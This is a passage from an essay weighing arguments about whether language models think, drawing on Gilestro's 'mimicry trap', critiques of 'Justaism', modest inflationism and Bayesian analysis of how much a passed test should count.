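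De Waal's argument relies on the species being related. Chimpanzees and humans inherited most of their brain structure from a common ancestor, but language models share no ancestor with us, so his appeal to simplicity doesn't apply to them. It is still wrong to dismiss a model's behavior before examining it, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that a model thinks like us if it acts like us.

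Insects are a closer comparison, because their brains are so different from ours. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist whose laboratory studies insect cognition, describes a 2017 experiment by Olli Loukola and colleagues. Bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar water. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the other bee move a more distant one. The bees had evidently learned more than a movement to copy. They deserve credit for this because the experimenters changed the task in a way that would have exposed mere copying, so nobody had to presume anything in the bees' favour.

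### Denials that no result could change

Gilestro's main concern is what he calls the mimicry trap. Someone assumes that a certain kind of being can't be intelligent. When the being does something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, the person reclassifies the behavior as imitation to preserve the assumption. Gilestro accepts that each step can be reasonable by itself. The trap is to combine them so that no evidence could change the verdict.

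Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poems appeared as a book in 1773. Printers had refused her work because they didn't believe that an African woman could have written it, and eighteen prominent men signed a statement that she had. Scholars disagree about whether the men ever met to question her. Despite the statement, Thomas Jefferson wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro concludes that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind.

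Gilestro says that the comparison concerns only the form of the mistake, since nothing in the debate about language models is comparable to slavery. He doesn't discuss another difference, which is that Wheatley was human and people already knew that humans write poems by thinking, so her critics were ignoring overwhelming evidence from the start. We have no such evidence about machines. The example shows how a denial can become immune to evidence, but not how likely it was to begin with that a machine could think.

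Gilestro proposes what he calls the concession test to find out whether a sceptic is in the trap. The sceptic imagines that models keep improving as they have for the past five years, until they match human experts at new tasks and researchers find ever richer structures inside them. The sceptic then says at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry. The answer has to be a test that someone could run and that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and the sceptic has to commit to it before the results come in.

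This is a good test of whether a position is open to evidence. Gilestro also uses Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't suppose more things exist than we need to. He argues that critics who say a model lacks "real" understanding, although it does everything an understanding system would do, are relying on a hidden essence that makes no observable difference. This objection is fair against critics who can't say what difference the essence makes. But a sceptic who thinks a model gets its answers from memory is making an ordinary claim about how the model works, and can test it by changing the problem.

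Gilestro also asks readers to imagine finding the same language model in an alien space probe, with no record of how it was built. He expects that many people would be readier to call it intelligent than they are now. This could reveal a prejudice against machines we built ourselves. But it is reasonable to be more impressed when we don't know that a model learned from human text, because that knowledge gives us another explanation for its human-sounding output. Gilestro agrees that a model's origin is real evidence, and only asks how much it should count compared with everything else we learn.

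His conclusion about the burden of proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests. He argues that flatly denying that language models are intelligent can no longer be the default position and needs evidence of its own. He calls this his most contested claim. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, and attributes it mostly to models with tools and memory rather than to base models. A person can accept all this and remain undecided about whether models understand meanings, provided they say what would change their mind.

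In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) criticise a similar habit, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named "Justaism" after phrases such as "it's just a next-token predictor" and "it's just a machine". People who say this often don't specify what ability the model is supposed to lack. Hussain and colleagues joke that, by the same reasoning, humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected us for having descendants.

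Hussain and colleagues also discuss a more careful position, that models could in principle have cognition but the burden of evidence should be very high because of the Eliza effect. They reply that people have the opposite bias too, and tend to regard human thought as unique. Their example is algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human advice to equally good or better advice from a computer program. This is weak support, because you can distrust a program's advice without having any view about whether it thinks. Even if both biases are real, we can't assume they cancel out. We would do better to rely on evidence that neither bias affects much, and Hussain and colleagues recommend clear tests that apply the same standard to people and models.

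They say "the jury is still out" on whether language models think. They also say their criticism doesn't apply to researchers who identify a particular weakness or explain what they think the models lack, such as a grasp of meaning. Stoljar and Zhang's detailed argument that ChatGPT isn't rational, for instance, may fail, but it isn't a case of Justaism.

### Fragile behaviour and causal origin

Grzankowski and colleagues go further than Hussain and colleagues by proposing a default. They think that if something talks coherently, knows about many subjects and seems to have interests, we should treat it as having a mind unless we find a reason not to. They then examine two kinds of reason that critics give.

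One objection to saying that models think is that their successes are fragile. A model may solve a problem but fail on a slightly altered version of it. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can count against an ability, but reply that people also fail in strange ways and still count as thinkers.

For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it was Noah. Some models have made a similar mistake with changed versions of an old riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question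 brings up a learned answer too quickly.

They add that it is hard to decide which human features a model must share to have beliefs. People tend to feel uncomfortable when they find evidence against their beliefs. If belief requires that discomfort, a system without feelings has no beliefs. If making simple assertions or choosing between actions is enough, a chess computer may have them. Until we settle this, we can't tell whether an unusual pattern of mistakes shows that a model lacks beliefs or only that its beliefs differ from ours.

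The other kind of reason concerns a model's causal origin. Some critics say we can explain everything a model does by its training to predict tokens, so there is no need to mention reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one about tokens is better. They doubt that the two compete, any more than explaining your behavior by your neurons competes with explaining it by your beliefs. They also point out that "it predicts tokens" fits anything a model might write, so it doesn't help us predict what the model will get right. If we say instead that the model can track what people believe, we can predict that it will pass other tests of that ability.

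Grzankowski and colleagues are right that the bare statement that models predict tokens does not compete with the claim that they reason. The mimicry hypothesis does compete with that claim, and it is just as informative, because it implies that a model that has learned shortcuts for familiar problems should fail on certain unfamiliar ones. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that pattern matching makes predictions of this kind, so their reply leaves the main dispute for experiments to settle.

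Other critics argue that a model's history rules out certain mental states. They may say, for example, that understanding language requires learning to share thoughts with a listener, which a model trained on text has never done. Grzankowski and colleagues place the burden of proof on these critics, who have to show both that such a history is necessary for the mental state and that models lack it. They are right about who has to make the argument. But if the critics fail, that only removes a reason to think that models don't understand language, and isn't evidence that they do.

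Grzankowski and colleagues defend only what they call "modest inflationism". They hold that we can legitimately attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to a model if it meets the conditions of some plausible, undemanding account of those states. On one such account, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a belief is an internal state that has a content and the right kind of effects. They argue that even if human belief involves more, a model with such states would have something genuinely mental. Their working hypothesis is that models sometimes do. They say that rational deliberation, like consciousness and moral agency, may require much more. Their default therefore supports the claim that models have beliefs more than the claim that models reason.

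### The missing update

When a model passes a test we thought required thinking, we can conclude either that the model thinks or that the test was easier than we assumed. tsvibt believes people tend to forget the second possibility. He agrees that language models are a surprisingly general kind of intelligence, but he says we should also learn from their success that what they do requires less general intelligence than we supposed. He calls this the "missing update".

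Chess is a good precedent. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. People concluded that chess didn't require general intelligence, rather than that Deep Blue had it.

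Bayes' theorem shows how much such a discovery matters. Suppose that a model would pass a certain test with probability 0.9 if it thinks and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the probability that it thinks was 0.2 beforehand, then after a pass it is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43.$$

Now suppose we find out that a model that doesn't think would pass with probability 0.6. The same pass then gives 0.18/0.66, or about 0.27. Someone who began at 0.5 gets higher figures:

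| Probability before the test | After a pass, if non-thinkers pass 30% of the time | After a pass, if non-thinkers pass 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A pass still raises the probability in every case, so the missing update weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse it. The table also shows that two people can agree completely about a test and still disagree about whether the model thinks. If both accept the 60% figure, one concludes that it probably doesn't and the other that it probably does.

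In practice we don't know how often a non-thinker would pass the test. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.2 that the model thinks, and consider non-thinker pass rates of 30% and 60% equally likely. After a pass, the probability that the model thinks rises to 0.33, and the probability that the test is the easier kind, with the 60% rate, rises from 0.5 to 0.61. A single pass should therefore make us more confident both that the model thinks and that the test was easy, which is very close to what tsvibt recommends.

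### When the revision is fair

Abram Demski, who debated this with tsvibt in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, partly agrees. He had expected a machine that could converse so fluently to understand more than today's models do. But he objects that tsvibt risks "god-of-the-gaps arguing", treating whatever machines can't do yet as the essential part of intelligence. He also considers that no update may be missing, and that language models may be like the first aeroplanes, which worked but had many faults that engineers later fixed.

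Suppose we start with a 0.2 probability that a model thinks, and it then passes five independent tests, each of which a thinker passes 90% of the time and a non-thinker 30%. The probability rises to 0.98. If a non-thinker passes each test 60% of the time, it rises only to 0.65. But if a sceptic decides after each pass that a non-thinker would also have passed 90% of the time, the probability stays at 0.2 however many tests the model passes, which makes the sceptic's denial untestable.

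Revising a test after a machine passes it is fair only if there is evidence against the test other than the pass itself. People had that evidence for Deep Blue because they knew how the program chose its moves. With a language model, researchers could give the test to simple programs that use known shortcuts and see how many pass. They could also look inside the network, or change the problems so that the suspected shortcut gives wrong answers. If five tests all allow the same shortcut, their results aren't independent, and it is fair to count them as little more than one test.

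A sceptic who raises the estimate of how often non-thinkers pass a test, because it was too easy for a pass to mean much, should also give less weight to failures. If non-thinkers pass 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model thinks from 0.2 to about 0.03. If they pass 60% of the time, a failure lowers it only to about 0.06.

It also helps to say in advance what the next result would mean. tsvibt has done this to some extent. Besides his predictions about new concepts, he predicted that in the next few years no model trained on 300 times less data would perform as well as the models of the time. He later thought the figure should have been 1,000 or 3,000. Other people can check this prediction, and it doesn't hold machines to a higher standard than people, who learn to talk from far less text than models do. But it is a better test of how efficiently a model learns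 than of whether it thinks, since something that learns slowly can still think.

Demski asked whether someone could build a test of the ability to pick up new analogies. tsvibt replied that such tests are usually short, clearly scored and similar to one another, so they are poor measures of what he cares about. He may be right, but he then has to judge models by long episodes of work that are hard to score, and others will find it difficult to check his judgement. His position is open to evidence but harder to test than Gilestro's concession test allows.

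### Whether both answers need support

Many people conclude that confident claims and confident denials that language models think both need support. Even the denial that a stone thinks has support, although one could object that nobody needs an argument for it. Stones don't solve problems, respond to questions or have any internal processes that could combine information, so almost everything we know about them is evidence that they don't think. Much less of what we know about language models counts against the idea that they think.

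We can also use the example's numbers to work out how much support each answer needs. Suppose a model passes one test that thinkers are three times as likely to pass as non-thinkers, and someone then says there is only a 2% chance that it thinks. They must have started at about 0.7%, and we can ask why they started there. To go from 20% to 98%, someone else would need evidence that a thinking model is about 196 times as likely to produce as a non-thinking one. Five independent passes on the original test would be enough, but if non-thinkers passed 60% of the time, it would take about 13.

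Starting at a 50% probability that a model reasons isn't neutral either, because the figure depends on how you divide the possibilities. If you have no idea how the model gets its answers, you might give reasoning and not reasoning a half each, or you might give reasoning, associating and memorising a third each. Ignorance alone doesn't settle which division to use, so the starting probability has to come from something you know.

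tsvibt and Demski disagree about exactly this, although their subject is general intelligence rather than thinking. tsvibt compares a computer to a pile of steel, which is very unlikely to be a bridge unless someone has worked out how to build one. Demski answers that a bridge becomes much more likely when people are trying to build one. Both points are sound. Developers do train models to solve problems, which makes it more likely that the models reason, but a developer can also succeed by producing a system that finds shortcuts.

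Someone who says "I don't know" doesn't have to defend a yes or a no. But if they can't name any result that would make them more or less confident, their uncertainty is as closed to evidence as Jefferson's denial.

How much support a claim needs depends more on how much it covers than on whether it is positive or negative. One well-controlled experiment was enough to show that Claude used an intermediate step when it answered the question about the spider. "Language models reason" and "no language model ever reasons" both need far more support, because each covers many models and many kinds of problem.
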